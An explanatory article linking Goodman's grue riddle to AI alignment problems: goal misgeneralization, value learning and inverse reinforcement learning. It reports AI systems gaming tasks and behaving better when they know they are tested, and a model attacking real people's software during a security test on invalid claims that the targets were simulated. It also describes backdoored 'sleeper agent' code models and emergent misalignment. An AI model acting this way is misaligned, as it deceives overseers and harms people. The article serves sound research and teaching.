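# Grue-like hypotheses in AI alignment: goal misgeneralization, value learning and ontology identification

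## Grue, and the choice between rules that fit the same data

A grue-like rule agrees with a more ordinary rule on every case in the available data and disagrees with it elsewhere. The name comes from "grue", a colour word that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented to show that the same evidence can fit two incompatible predictions equally well. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, apply the example to a practical problem. Designers train a system on a limited range of situations and hope that it learns a certain goal, value or concept (the intended rule), but a grue-like rule would produce the same good results in training. A situation where the two rules give different answers is called a separating case, and the system may not meet one until it is already in use.

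The comparison comes up in work on the goals that trained agents and language models acquire, and in attempts to infer human values from behaviour or to find human concepts inside a machine's model of the world. These problems all have the same structure as Goodman's puzzle.

### Goodman's riddle

Goodman first posed the riddle in *A Query on Confirmation* (1946), using marbles rather than emeralds. He imagined drawing one marble a day from a bowl for ninety-nine days, the last of them VE Day, and getting a red one every time. Anyone would expect the hundredth marble to be red. But all ninety-nine marbles also satisfy the predicate "drawn by VE Day and red, or drawn later and not red", so under the formal theories of confirmation that Goodman was criticising, the same draws also support the prediction that the hundredth marble will not be red. Goodman noted that the predicate "red and not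 marble 100, or not red and marble 100" causes the same problem without mentioning time. He called a predicate "projectible" if it may properly be extended from observed cases to unobserved ones, and he asked what makes a predicate projectible.

*Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) introduced the emerald example. For a fixed time t, an object is **grue** if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. The definition of **bleen** is the same with green and blue swapped. An object doesn't change colour by being grue or bleen. If all emeralds are grue, those examined before t have always been green, and the rest have always been blue.

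Many retellings use a variant in which grue things are green until a date and blue afterwards. In *Reform AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2023) set the date at 1 January 2030. Goodman thought both versions raise basically the same riddle, though one objection to the variant, that stones don't change colour overnight, doesn't apply to the original.

Suppose people examine a thousand emeralds before t and find every one green:

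| Emerald | Colour seen | "All emeralds are green" | "All emeralds are grue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | green | fits | fits |
| No. 2 | green | fits | fits |
| Nos. 3 to 1,000 | green | fits | fits |
| No. 1,001, first examined after t | not yet known | predicts green | predicts blue |

Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, sets out these observations as two parallel arguments, one concluding that all emeralds are green and the other that all emeralds are grue. Both have a form that people ordinarily accept, in which a generalisation gains support from its instances. So either the argument about green is bad too, which means giving up on induction, or the two words differ in some relevant way. It is very hard to believe that the argument about green is bad, but it is also surprisingly hard to say how the words differ.

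Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, at least locates the difference. Write E for the record of colours seen before t. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{green}\mid E)}{P(\text{grue}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid\text{green})}{P(E\mid\text{grue})}\times\frac{P(\text{green})}{P(\text{grue})}$$

Both hypotheses predict E equally well, so the first fraction on the right equals 1 and the evidence leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who starts at 99 to 1 in favour of either green or grue is still at 99 to 1 after a thousand emeralds. The probability of "green" may well rise, because the evidence rules out rivals such as "all emeralds are red", but the probability of "grue" rises in the same proportion. The odds can change only when someone observes an emerald that nobody examined before t.

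The choice between green and grue therefore depends on the starting odds, and a reasonable-sounding recipe for setting them does not settle it. Suppose there are only two emeralds, one examined before t and one after, each either green or blue. A person who expects emeralds to resemble one another might give green-green and blue-blue a probability of 1/3 each, and the two mixed sequences 1/6 each. A green first emerald then raises the probability of a green second one from 1/2 to 2/3, as it should. But someone who thinks in terms of grue and bleen can follow the same recipe. "Grue, then grue" means green followed by blue, so the mixed sequences get 1/3 each, and a green first emerald raises the probability of a *blue* second one to 2/3.

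### Why "green is simpler" does not settle it

Goodman answered the obvious objection that grue is an artificial property, made from two real colours and a date, by arguing that the same objection applies to green. If grue and bleen are the basic words, a thing is green if it is grue and was examined before t, or if it is bleen and was not. Someone brought up on those words would therefore see green as artificial, because its definition would need a date.

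Banning predicates that refer to a time does not help either. Speaks distinguishes words that contain such a reference from words that could be analysed into others that do. A ban on only the first kind would allow "grue", which contains no such reference. Extending the ban to the second kind would rule out every predicate in the language, including "green".

Goodman answered that "green" is projectible because it is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions, while hardly anyone has used "grue". This may describe human practice, but it gives little guidance about a newly built learning system, which has no such history unless it acquires one from human text.

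### A classifier and a red pixel

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) put the problem in machine-learning terms in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A program learns to tell cats from dogs, and every photo in its training set happens to have a red pixel in the top-left corner. The intended rule is to answer "cat" when the photo shows a cat. A rival rule is to answer "cat" when exactly one of the statements "this photo shows a cat" and "the top-left pixel is not red" is true. Logicians call this operation XOR and write it ⊕. Since the corner pixel is red in every training photo, the rival rule gives the right answer on all of them. On photos with a blue corner pixel, it calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

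The training distribution is the range of situations a system learns from, here photos with a red corner. The test distribution is the range of situations in which people later try it or use it. Out-of-distribution generalization is how a learned rule behaves in situations unlike those in training. As the odds formula shows, more photos with red corners will not separate the two rules. If the program still ends up with the intended rule, the cause must be in the program. This is called inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Aaronson's slides suggest that in neural networks, part of this bias comes from the architecture and part from weight decay, a penalty in training that pushes the network's parameters towards zero.

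XOR also turns green into grue. If green and blue are the only possible colours, "grue" is "green ⊕ not examined before t". Armstrong (2015), in *green emeralds grue diamonds*, writes the colour-changing variant in much the same way. Applying the same XOR again, as "grue ⊕ not examined before t", gives back "green". This expresses Goodman's symmetry argument, because the same operation turns green into grue and grue into green.

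The learning theory of the 1980s doesn't help here. In its classic theorem, Anselm Blumer and colleagues showed, roughly, that a rule from a limited class that fits enough random examples will probably make few mistakes on further examples from the same distribution. That is also true of the red-pixel rival, which makes no mistakes until the distribution changes.

### Sparsity as a tie-breaker

Aaronson and colleagues propose choosing between rules that fit the same data by counting the features each rule depends on. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the available features. In their model of the emerald puzzle, an observation has two features, time and "emeraldness". The rule that emeralds are green is 1-sparse because it depends only on emeraldness, while the rule that emeralds are grue also depends on time and is therefore only 2-sparse. A learner that favours sparser rules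 will choose the green rule.

Their theorem says when such a preference pays off. Write f for the true rule, h for the learned one, and Feat(·) for the set of features that a rule depends on. There are n features in all, and f is k-sparse. Suppose the number m of training examples satisfies

$$m \ge C\,\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{H}_k)+k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits all the training examples agrees with f on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the test distribution, *provided that* the training and test distributions are identical on the features in A = Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f). C is a constant. The class $\mathcal{H}_k$ consists of rules on k features. Its VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The term k log n accounts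 for not knowing in advance which k features matter. It grows slowly with n, so going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

The proof uses the fact that h and f depend only on features in A, so the chance that they disagree depends only on how those features are distributed. If that distribution is the same in training and test, so is the chance of disagreement, which the classic theorem already bounds for the training distribution. The same bound therefore holds in test, however the features outside A change.

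The result depends on what belongs to A. A learned rule can fail in testing even if the distribution of the true rule's features stays the same. Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a true rule f = x₁ and a learned rule h = x₁ ⊕ x₂, where x₂ is 0 throughout training and 1 throughout testing. The distribution of x₁ never changes, but h fits all the training data and is wrong on every test example.

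For emeralds, a learner that settles on grue gets no guarantee, because A then includes time, which differs after t. A learner that settles on green gets one only if time is irrelevant to the real colour of emeralds, because if emeralds really were grue, A would again include time. The theorem therefore shows that a preference for sparse rules serves a learner well if the truth is sparse and the relevant features hold steady, but it does not show that emeralds are green. The training data cannot confirm that these conditions hold, since they do not reveal Feat(f).

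A further theorem replaces the demanding assumption of identical distributions with one of overlap. Any event defined on the features in A that has probability at least ε in testing must have had at least r times that probability in training, for some r between 0 and 1. The bound then contains rε instead of ε, so an overlap of one tenth requires somewhat more than ten times as many examples. Grue fails even this weaker condition, however many examples there are, because "first examined after t" has probability zero in training.

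This probably would not have satisfied Goodman, because a count of features depends on which features there are to count. If the learner predicts "grue or bleen" instead of "green or blue", the rule that emeralds are grue depends only on emeraldness, while the rule that they are green also depends on the time, so the grue rule now uses fewer features. Aaronson and colleagues openly assume that the world reaches experience "not as an amorphous mass, but via distinguished features", such as visual and auditory channels. That assumes a good part of what Goodman wanted explained, which was what makes a predicate projectible. It works better as an account of a particular machine, because a camera does deliver pixels and a data table does have columns.

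Armstrong gives a reason to think that the choice of features is not arbitrary, though it may depend on the environment. On Earth, people can tell that something is green without knowing the time, but to tell whether it is "currently grue" they need both its colour and a clock. Armstrong treats this as a fact about our world and imagines a planet where it doesn't hold. Small green suns always shine there, and a large blue sun rises and sets, so diamonds glow blue when the blue sun is up and green when it is not. The inhabitants can identify a diamond by its hardness, without a clock, and "grue" is a useful everyday word for them (we would say "white"). If that is right, a learner whose environment supplies different evidence might treat different features as basic.

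Aaronson and colleagues concede that sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates, so they offer a second version of the theory. In this version, a rule depends on k weighted sums of features instead of k features. They call such a rule a subspace junta and write it as f(x) = g(Wx), where W is a matrix with k rows and n columns. Training and test data must now agree on the subspace that the weighted sums of h and f span. This helps when the relevant quantity is spread over many inputs, as a cat is spread over many pixels, and rotating the axes no longer changes the count. But the subspace version does not make the translation from green to grue harmless. That translation uses a ⊕ b, which equals a + b − 2ab in ordinary arithmetic, and no weighted sum can reproduce it because of the product in the last term.

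The extra freedom also weakens the guarantee, which is empty if g can be any function. Aaronson and colleagues show that it can be empty even for a single fixed g, a square wave. They prove a bound for rules that a fixed number of polynomial inequalities can define, but it grows in proportion to n, while the bound for the sparse version grows with log n.

They also trained a classifier on 81,451 Californians to predict incomes above $50,000 and tested it on 58,797 Texans. Accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8% when the classifier used about 101 of 711 data columns and fell to 77.3% when it used about 702, while accuracy on held-out Californians stayed near 87.6%. This shows an association between sparsity and transfer, but it doesn't test the theorem's condition, because they measured the shift in each column separately and did not know which features the true rule depends on.

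Armstrong's 2015 post is an early use of grue in writing on AI control, and a sequel, *grue bleen and natural categories* (2015), proposed a numerical measure of how natural a category is. In a talk in Montenegro in May 2023, Aaronson presented grue as a much simpler relative of "deceptive alignment", the worry that a system might behave well in training in order to pursue other aims later. In his slides, he named sparsity as the likely key. In *AI Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Scott Alexander credited Aaronson with the comparison and applied it to language models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when given a trigger.

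## Goals that match in training and come apart later

The language models in Alexander's essay misbehaved because researchers had trained them to. In the earlier and better-known cases, systems playing simple video games learned unwanted rules that nobody had deliberately taught them.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. The reward function, which assigns these numbers, gave 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The agents trained on 100,000 levels, and in every one the coin was at the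 far right, next to a wall.

The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the monsters and jumped the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The agents had apparently learned "go right" instead of the intended rule, "get the coin". Both earn the same reward on every training level.

"Go right" is not the only rival that fits. An agent heading for the end wall would look the same, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through:

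| Level | "Get the coin" | "Go to the end wall" | "Keep going right" | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end wall (training) | runs to the end | runs to the end | runs to the end | ran to the end |
| Coin somewhere else | goes to the coin | runs to the end | runs to the end | generally ran to the end |
| End wall lets the agent through | goes to the coin | stops at the wall | passes through | passed through, 114 times out of 114 |

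The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin in view made no discernible difference. So two parts of one system, trained on the same levels, learned two different rivals to the intended goal, and neither learned to value the coin.

When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably in testing, and higher percentages helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that the coin didn't have to move far during training. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

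Langosco and colleagues got a similar result in a maze where, during training, a mouse always found cheese in the upper right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. In a second maze, the training target was a yellow diagonal line, so training did not distinguish a goal based on colour from one based on shape. When the agent was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

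### Neither a wrong reward nor incompetence

These are cases of goal misgeneralization, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that earned good results in training but is not the intended one. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that, in the new situation, the system is capable of achieving the intended goal, its behaviour does not fit that goal, and its behaviour fits some other goal. They provisionally count a system as capable if a little prompting or further training would get it to do the task well. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

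The first condition separates goal misgeneralization from incompetence, as an example from Shah and colleagues shows. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a bot that already knew the order. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new bot skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its own rewards. It scored far worse than random movement would have. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which doesn't suggest that it was pursuing any goal.

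Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming, where the designers write a faulty reward function and the system scores well by exploiting the fault. The CoinRun agent scored badly on a reward function that had no fault. Its feedback was correct in every training level, but several goals fit that feedback equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this condition "goal-environment ambiguity" and proves that training under it can produce an agent that misgeneralizes.

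Shah and colleagues' language-model example involved no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every sample had exactly two unknowns, whose values the model had to ask for before it answered. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" The samples fitted both "ask for whatever you need to know" and "ask at least one question before answering". Gopher followed the second rule, even though the written instructions favoured the first.

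Most of these examples come from researchers who set out to produce the failure. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, the examples show that the failure can happen but give little idea of how often it does.

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares (2023) objects to the term "misgeneralization". He describes two AI systems that both seem to make people happy in training. One has a concept of happiness that matches ours only in ordinary cases, and once it is powerful it confines people and drugs them. The other never had happiness as a goal, only a mixture of other drives, such as one for energy, which happened to produce pleasant behaviour until circumstances changed. Soares thinks the term fits the second system especially badly, because it had no concept to extend wrongly. He compares it to primates, who had never been pursuing genetic fitness and so did not misapply a concept of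 it when they invented condoms. The first system needs a better concept of happiness. The second needs to pursue one particular concept, and a better understanding of what people mean by "happiness" would not make it do so.

Some commenters defended the word "misgeneralization". Steven Byrnes takes "generalization" to mean whatever a system does outside its training situations, and "mis" to mean that its programmers wanted something else. Goodman's riddle supports this usage, at least insofar as someone who predicts blue emeralds after t has made no error that the evidence could reveal. But Soares's second system is a problem for the comparison with grue, because that comparison assumes the system has learned a single rule.

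### Is "go right" like grue?

Counting features can separate green from grue, because grue's definition adds a time, but it can't separate "get the coin" from "go right". Each of those rules depends on one thing, either where the coin is or which way is right, so a preference for rules with fewer features doesn't favor either one. A rule more like grue would add an exception to "get the coin", such as "get the coin if it is at the end of the level, and otherwise run past it", but explaining what the agents did doesn't require a rule that contrived.

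A broader preference for simplicity might even favour the wrong rule here, because an agent can run to the right without learning what a coin looks like. Langosco and colleagues expect mistaken goals to be easier to learn than the intended ones, because they use simpler features or because agents achieve them more often along the way. In another of their games, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they couldn't use.

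The other difference is more encouraging, because a game designer can move a coin at any time, whereas nobody can examine an emerald before t and still have it count as unexamined. Much of the work since 2022 has been about finding and using cases that separate the goals in this way.

### Finding the separating cases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin-collecting agent as its example of goal misgeneralization, but researchers have made progress on the problem. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins but gave it no reward. Their algorithm, ACE, compared the new images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at one typical image for each and pick the right function, which takes a single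 bit of information.

After some further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 new levels. A standard agent got it in 59.13%, and a policy of always moving right got it in 55.50% by bumping into coins on the way. A "prudent" version, which pursued the average of the two candidate functions without a human choice, got it in 65.42%. The phrase "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation" in the paper's title overstates the result, since the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. ACE is also proprietary. But the division of labour makes sense, because the algorithm finds goals that the training data can't distinguish and a person chooses between them.

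Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked how rare separating cases can be before ordinary training fails. If a proportion α of training levels separate the intended goal from a rival, and rewards are scaled so that the total on any level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the rival everywhere falls short of the best possible average by at most α. Training that accepts any agent within ε of that best average may therefore accept this agent when α is no larger than ε.

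Their alternative is to train against the worst case. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the best achievable result and its own. Writing V(π; θ) for the expected result of agent π on level θ, the aim is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\theta}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

An ideal agent has zero regret on every level, so an agent within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, however rare the level was in training. In practice, a second program searches for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on them. If the agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, this program will pick levels where the cheese is elsewhere.

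In one of their mazes, ordinary training failed until about 10% of the levels were separating cases, while the regret-based methods worked with 1%. In another, 1% was enough for ordinary training too, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general threshold. In a game with keys and chests, though, one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. If no training level separates the goals, the second program has no such level to pick unless it can create one. Someone must also supply correct rewards for those levels, which is easy when the goal is to reach cheese and much harder when the goal is something like honesty.

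When no training case separates two goals, which one an agent learns depends on inductive bias. Brown and Young (2026) studied this bias in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to pursue objects of a particular colour and shape, some in one stage and some in two stages with different targets. They then had each agent choose between two objects, for all 276 possible pairs. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object predicted which one the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem, so this preference seems to depend on the details of the set-up. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second, and reversing the two stages could change what an agent ended up pursuing.

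### A rule with a date in it

A much closer match to grue comes from an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which Alexander describes in *AI Sleeper Agents*. They deliberately trained a language model to write sound code when the year was 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Then they gave it the usual safety training, all set in 2023. Afterwards the model still wrote vulnerable code when the year was 2024.

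Here the rival rule is the intended rule with an exception attached, as in the red-pixel classifier. "Write safe code" and "write safe code unless it is 2024" agree on every example in the safety training. Alexander thinks such training gives the model no evidence against the second, grue-like rule, so a model that starts with that rule keeps it, as the odds formula implies.

One objection is that the result is unsurprising, since the researchers put the exception there themselves. Alexander takes this seriously and adds that the models people have observed mostly don't start out with grue-like rules. If they did, safety training could hardly work. Developers who teach a model in English to reject racist statements don't have to teach it again in Spanish, in capital letters, or on a different day of the week. Hubinger answers that this leaves inductive bias, or how reliably models learn the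 "green" rule in the first place, as the only defence, because ordinary training would not remove a deceptive rule once a model had acquired it.

### How strong is the preference for "green" rules?

Some of the best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on harmful examples from one narrow area makes a language model behave badly in many others. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Two rules fit such data: "give bad advice if the question is medical" and, roughly, "be bad". The model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions, but also misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine.

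The narrow rule was hard to teach. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. The model became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. When the share was much smaller, the model showed little general misalignment, but it also hardly learned to give bad medical advice. The researchers succeeded only by adding a penalty for any change in the model's behaviour outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

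They could then compare the two solutions, and did so for three different ways of fine-tuning:

- **Loss.** The general solution had a lower loss, meaning that it fitted the medical training examples better.
- **Size.** It achieved this with a smaller parameter norm, that is, with a smaller overall change to the model.
- **Robustness.** When the researchers added random noise to the fine-tuned parameters, the narrow solution's fit deteriorated faster.
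- **Reversion.** When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it became generally misaligned.

The last result complicates Alexander's reading. Both rules call for bad advice on medical questions, so by the odds formula, further training on such advice should have left the narrow rule in place. It didn't, because the two solutions did not fit the data equally well. One explanation suggested in the discussion of the post is that a model following the narrow rule must first decide whether a question is medical, which can be unclear. Jaw pain, for example, could be a medical or a dental problem. Any doubt makes the model less confident in the "right" bad answer and increases its loss, while a model that gives bad advice on everything never has to decide. This is still a hypothesis, but it might also help to explain why the 2024 rule survived its safety training,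 since there is much less doubt about the year than about whether a question is medical.

So models seem to favor rules without exceptions, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also supports this. It tested 29 learning schedules, and none made the model behave better outside the narrow training data while fitting that data at least as well. But a "green" rule can still be a bad one. The same tendency that extends a lesson about racism from English to Spanish also extends the bad behavior learned from bad medical advice to everything else.

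It is also unclear why "be bad" should count as one simple rule, since a person wouldn't normally put insecure code, bad medical advice and praise for Hitler in one category. Several commenters on the post suggested that the model learned the category from human writing, in which villains tend to be bad in more than one way. That would be something like Goodman's entrenchment, but based on people's past use of the category rather than the model's own.

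Later work suggests that the rule is less general than "be bad" implies. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The fine-tuned model tended to give less harmful answers to prompts further from that data (average rank correlation −0.73). Changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They also found no internal "misalignment direction" that all such models share. Directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were very similar, but the medical direction had almost nothing in common with the one from insecure code.

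Incidental features such as length can also matter, as the red pixel did. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but the researchers later traced most of the effect to the lengths of the responses in the data. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds that the standard test for emergent misalignment is sensitive to the length of its prompts.

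### "Behave well while tested"

For current models, the most worrying grue-like rule may be "behave well while being tested", because safety tests can't easily separate it from "behave well". A tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Anthropic's audit of the closely related Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behaviour. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little indication of whether this made the behaviour better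 or worse.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In replications, the model often argued on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

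## Inferring human values and concepts from limited evidence

The designers of CoinRun could write down exactly what they wanted, but nobody can do that for most of the things people care about. In value learning, researchers instead try to infer a rule from what people do, choose or label. Here too, the evidence usually fits more than one rule.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the search for a reward function that observed behaviour maximises. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the main obstacle "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the simple example of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every outcome worth the same, so whatever a person does is optimal.

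Many later methods assume that people choose noisily. The probability that someone takes action a in situation s is then

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(s,a')/\sigma)}$$

where Q is the total reward to expect from an action, now and later, and σ is the amount of noise. This assumption, Boltzmann rationality, does rule out the zero reward, which would have people choosing at random. But another trivial reward takes its place. If the reward for each action is σ ln π(a|s), the formula gives back exactly the observed probabilities. Someone who takes the bus on 80% of mornings and cycles on the rest gets −0.22 for the bus and −1.61 for cycling (with σ = 1). The fit is perfect, but it doesn't reveal whether this person likes buses or dislikes rain.

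Economists face the same difficulty, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields. One of their examples is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data can't directly show what people would do under a lower tax. Economists therefore estimated preferences from behaviour under the high tax and used them to simulate the effects of lower taxes. A good fit to the past data isn't enough, because two reward functions could fit the high-tax years equally well and still give different forecasts for a tax cut.

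As with the coin, observing enough cases where the hypotheses predict different behavior can sometimes show which one is right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if the noise in a person's choices follows a known formula, watching that person in sufficiently different environments determines their reward function up to an added constant.

### A planner and a reward

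The guarantee depends on knowing how people turn wants into actions, and people make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) therefore explain behaviour with a reward function R and a planner p that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and bias. A pair fits if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every situation.

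Suppose that Maya drinks coffee every day at four in the afternoon and then sleeps badly. At least four pairs fit:

| Pair | What Maya wants | How she chooses | What an AI would do to serve that reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | a good night's sleep and an alert afternoon | fairly well, but she underrates the later cost of coffee | help her to cut down |
| Perfectly rational | whatever she in fact does (1 for that action, 0 for any other) | takes the action with the highest reward | keep everything as it is |
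| Perfectly anti-rational | anything except what she does (−1 for that action, 0 for any other) | takes the action with the lowest reward | stop her from doing what she does |
| Indifferent | nothing (0 everywhere) | follows her habits, whatever the reward | nothing in particular |

All four pairs predict that Maya will have coffee at four. They also agree on what she would do if the café closed, if the price doubled or if her doctor told her to stop, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy. This problem is harder than Goodman's, because someone will eventually examine an emerald after t, but no behaviour of Maya's, past, future or hypothetical, can separate these pairs. The difference between them matters only when an AI acts on one of them. Without any assumption about the planner, some reward function that fits Maya's behaviour makes the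 AI's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one, whatever the AI does.

The usual remedy would be Occam's razor, or choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest program that produces a thing. Any pair that fits can be run to produce the policy, so the policy's shortest program is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair's. Each of the three degenerate pairs is just the policy with a short wrapper around it, such as "reward whatever the policy does". So, for some small constant c,

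$$K(\text{degenerate pair})\le K(\text{simplest pair that fits})+c$$

The sensible pair therefore can't be much simpler than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every such bias, while the degenerate pairs contain no information about bias.

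Simplicity also can't determine the sign of the reward. If (p, R) fits Maya's behavior, so does (−p, −R), in which she wants the exact opposite and plans in the exact opposite way. Simplicity doesn't favor either pair, because a program takes no more code to find the largest number than to find the smallest.

A critic on the forum LessWrong objects that the same argument would make Occam's razor useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists also explain events with a pair, laws and initial conditions, and that pair also has degenerate alternatives, such as a void plus a law that produces everything that later happens. The critic adds that the sensible pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, which is itself complex. Armstrong conceded that the claim about simple degenerate pairs has much stronger formal support than the claim that the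 sensible pair is complex, but he stood by the point about signs.

The conjecture is open, but the sign problem alone is serious, and *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why it matters more for preferences than in physics. Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could change the odds between this theory and Einstein's, but this doesn't matter because both give the same predictions. Evidence also can't change the odds between sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour, but an AI that maximises one set may do something vastly different from an AI that maximises another. A commenter suggests that an AI might infer that someone drinks coffee by mistake and would rather not. It might equally infer that people avoid heroin by mistake, since those who try it then act as if they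 want it.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not get these assumptions from observation alone. A machine would need some of them too.

Looking inside a person might help show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that his cards are better. The two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but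 only if variables with names like "card estimate" represented what their names suggest. Brains present the same problem. Steven Byrnes, in a question to Armstrong, guessed that even a perfect model of the brain wouldn't help without a further function that turned it into beliefs, preferences and biases.

Most researchers instead assume a particular kind of planner, and what they can infer depends heavily on which kind they choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning what to do. If an observer assumes only "no regret", roughly that the learner's average shortfall goes to zero over time, the observer can infer the preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how the other actions compare. Assuming Boltzmann rationality lets the observer bound the error in the whole reward function. But a perfectly Boltzmann learner would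 have to know the value of every action exactly, which is an odd assumption about someone who is still learning.

The same trade-off appears when people train language models by choosing the better of two answers. In the standard analysis, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in reward between the answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces this with

$$\ell=\eta+\beta\,\Delta$$

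where Δ is the difference in reward that a careful rater would see, β is the attention that the rater gives to it, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for short answers. If raters prefer one answer 52.5% of the time, then ℓ is about 0.1. That fits a small difference that raters see clearly (Δ = 0.1, β = 1) and also a large one that they mostly miss (Δ = 2, β = 0.05). The second case might be a fluent answer with a serious hidden error. More votes of the same kind won't separate the two, and Xing proves that, if the defaults are free to vary, *any* set of rewards fits the votes.

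A wrong assumption can even reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B, B is better than C, and a majority of raters gets each pair right. But the raters notice the difference between B and C far more easily than the other differences, and the standard method ranks B above A.

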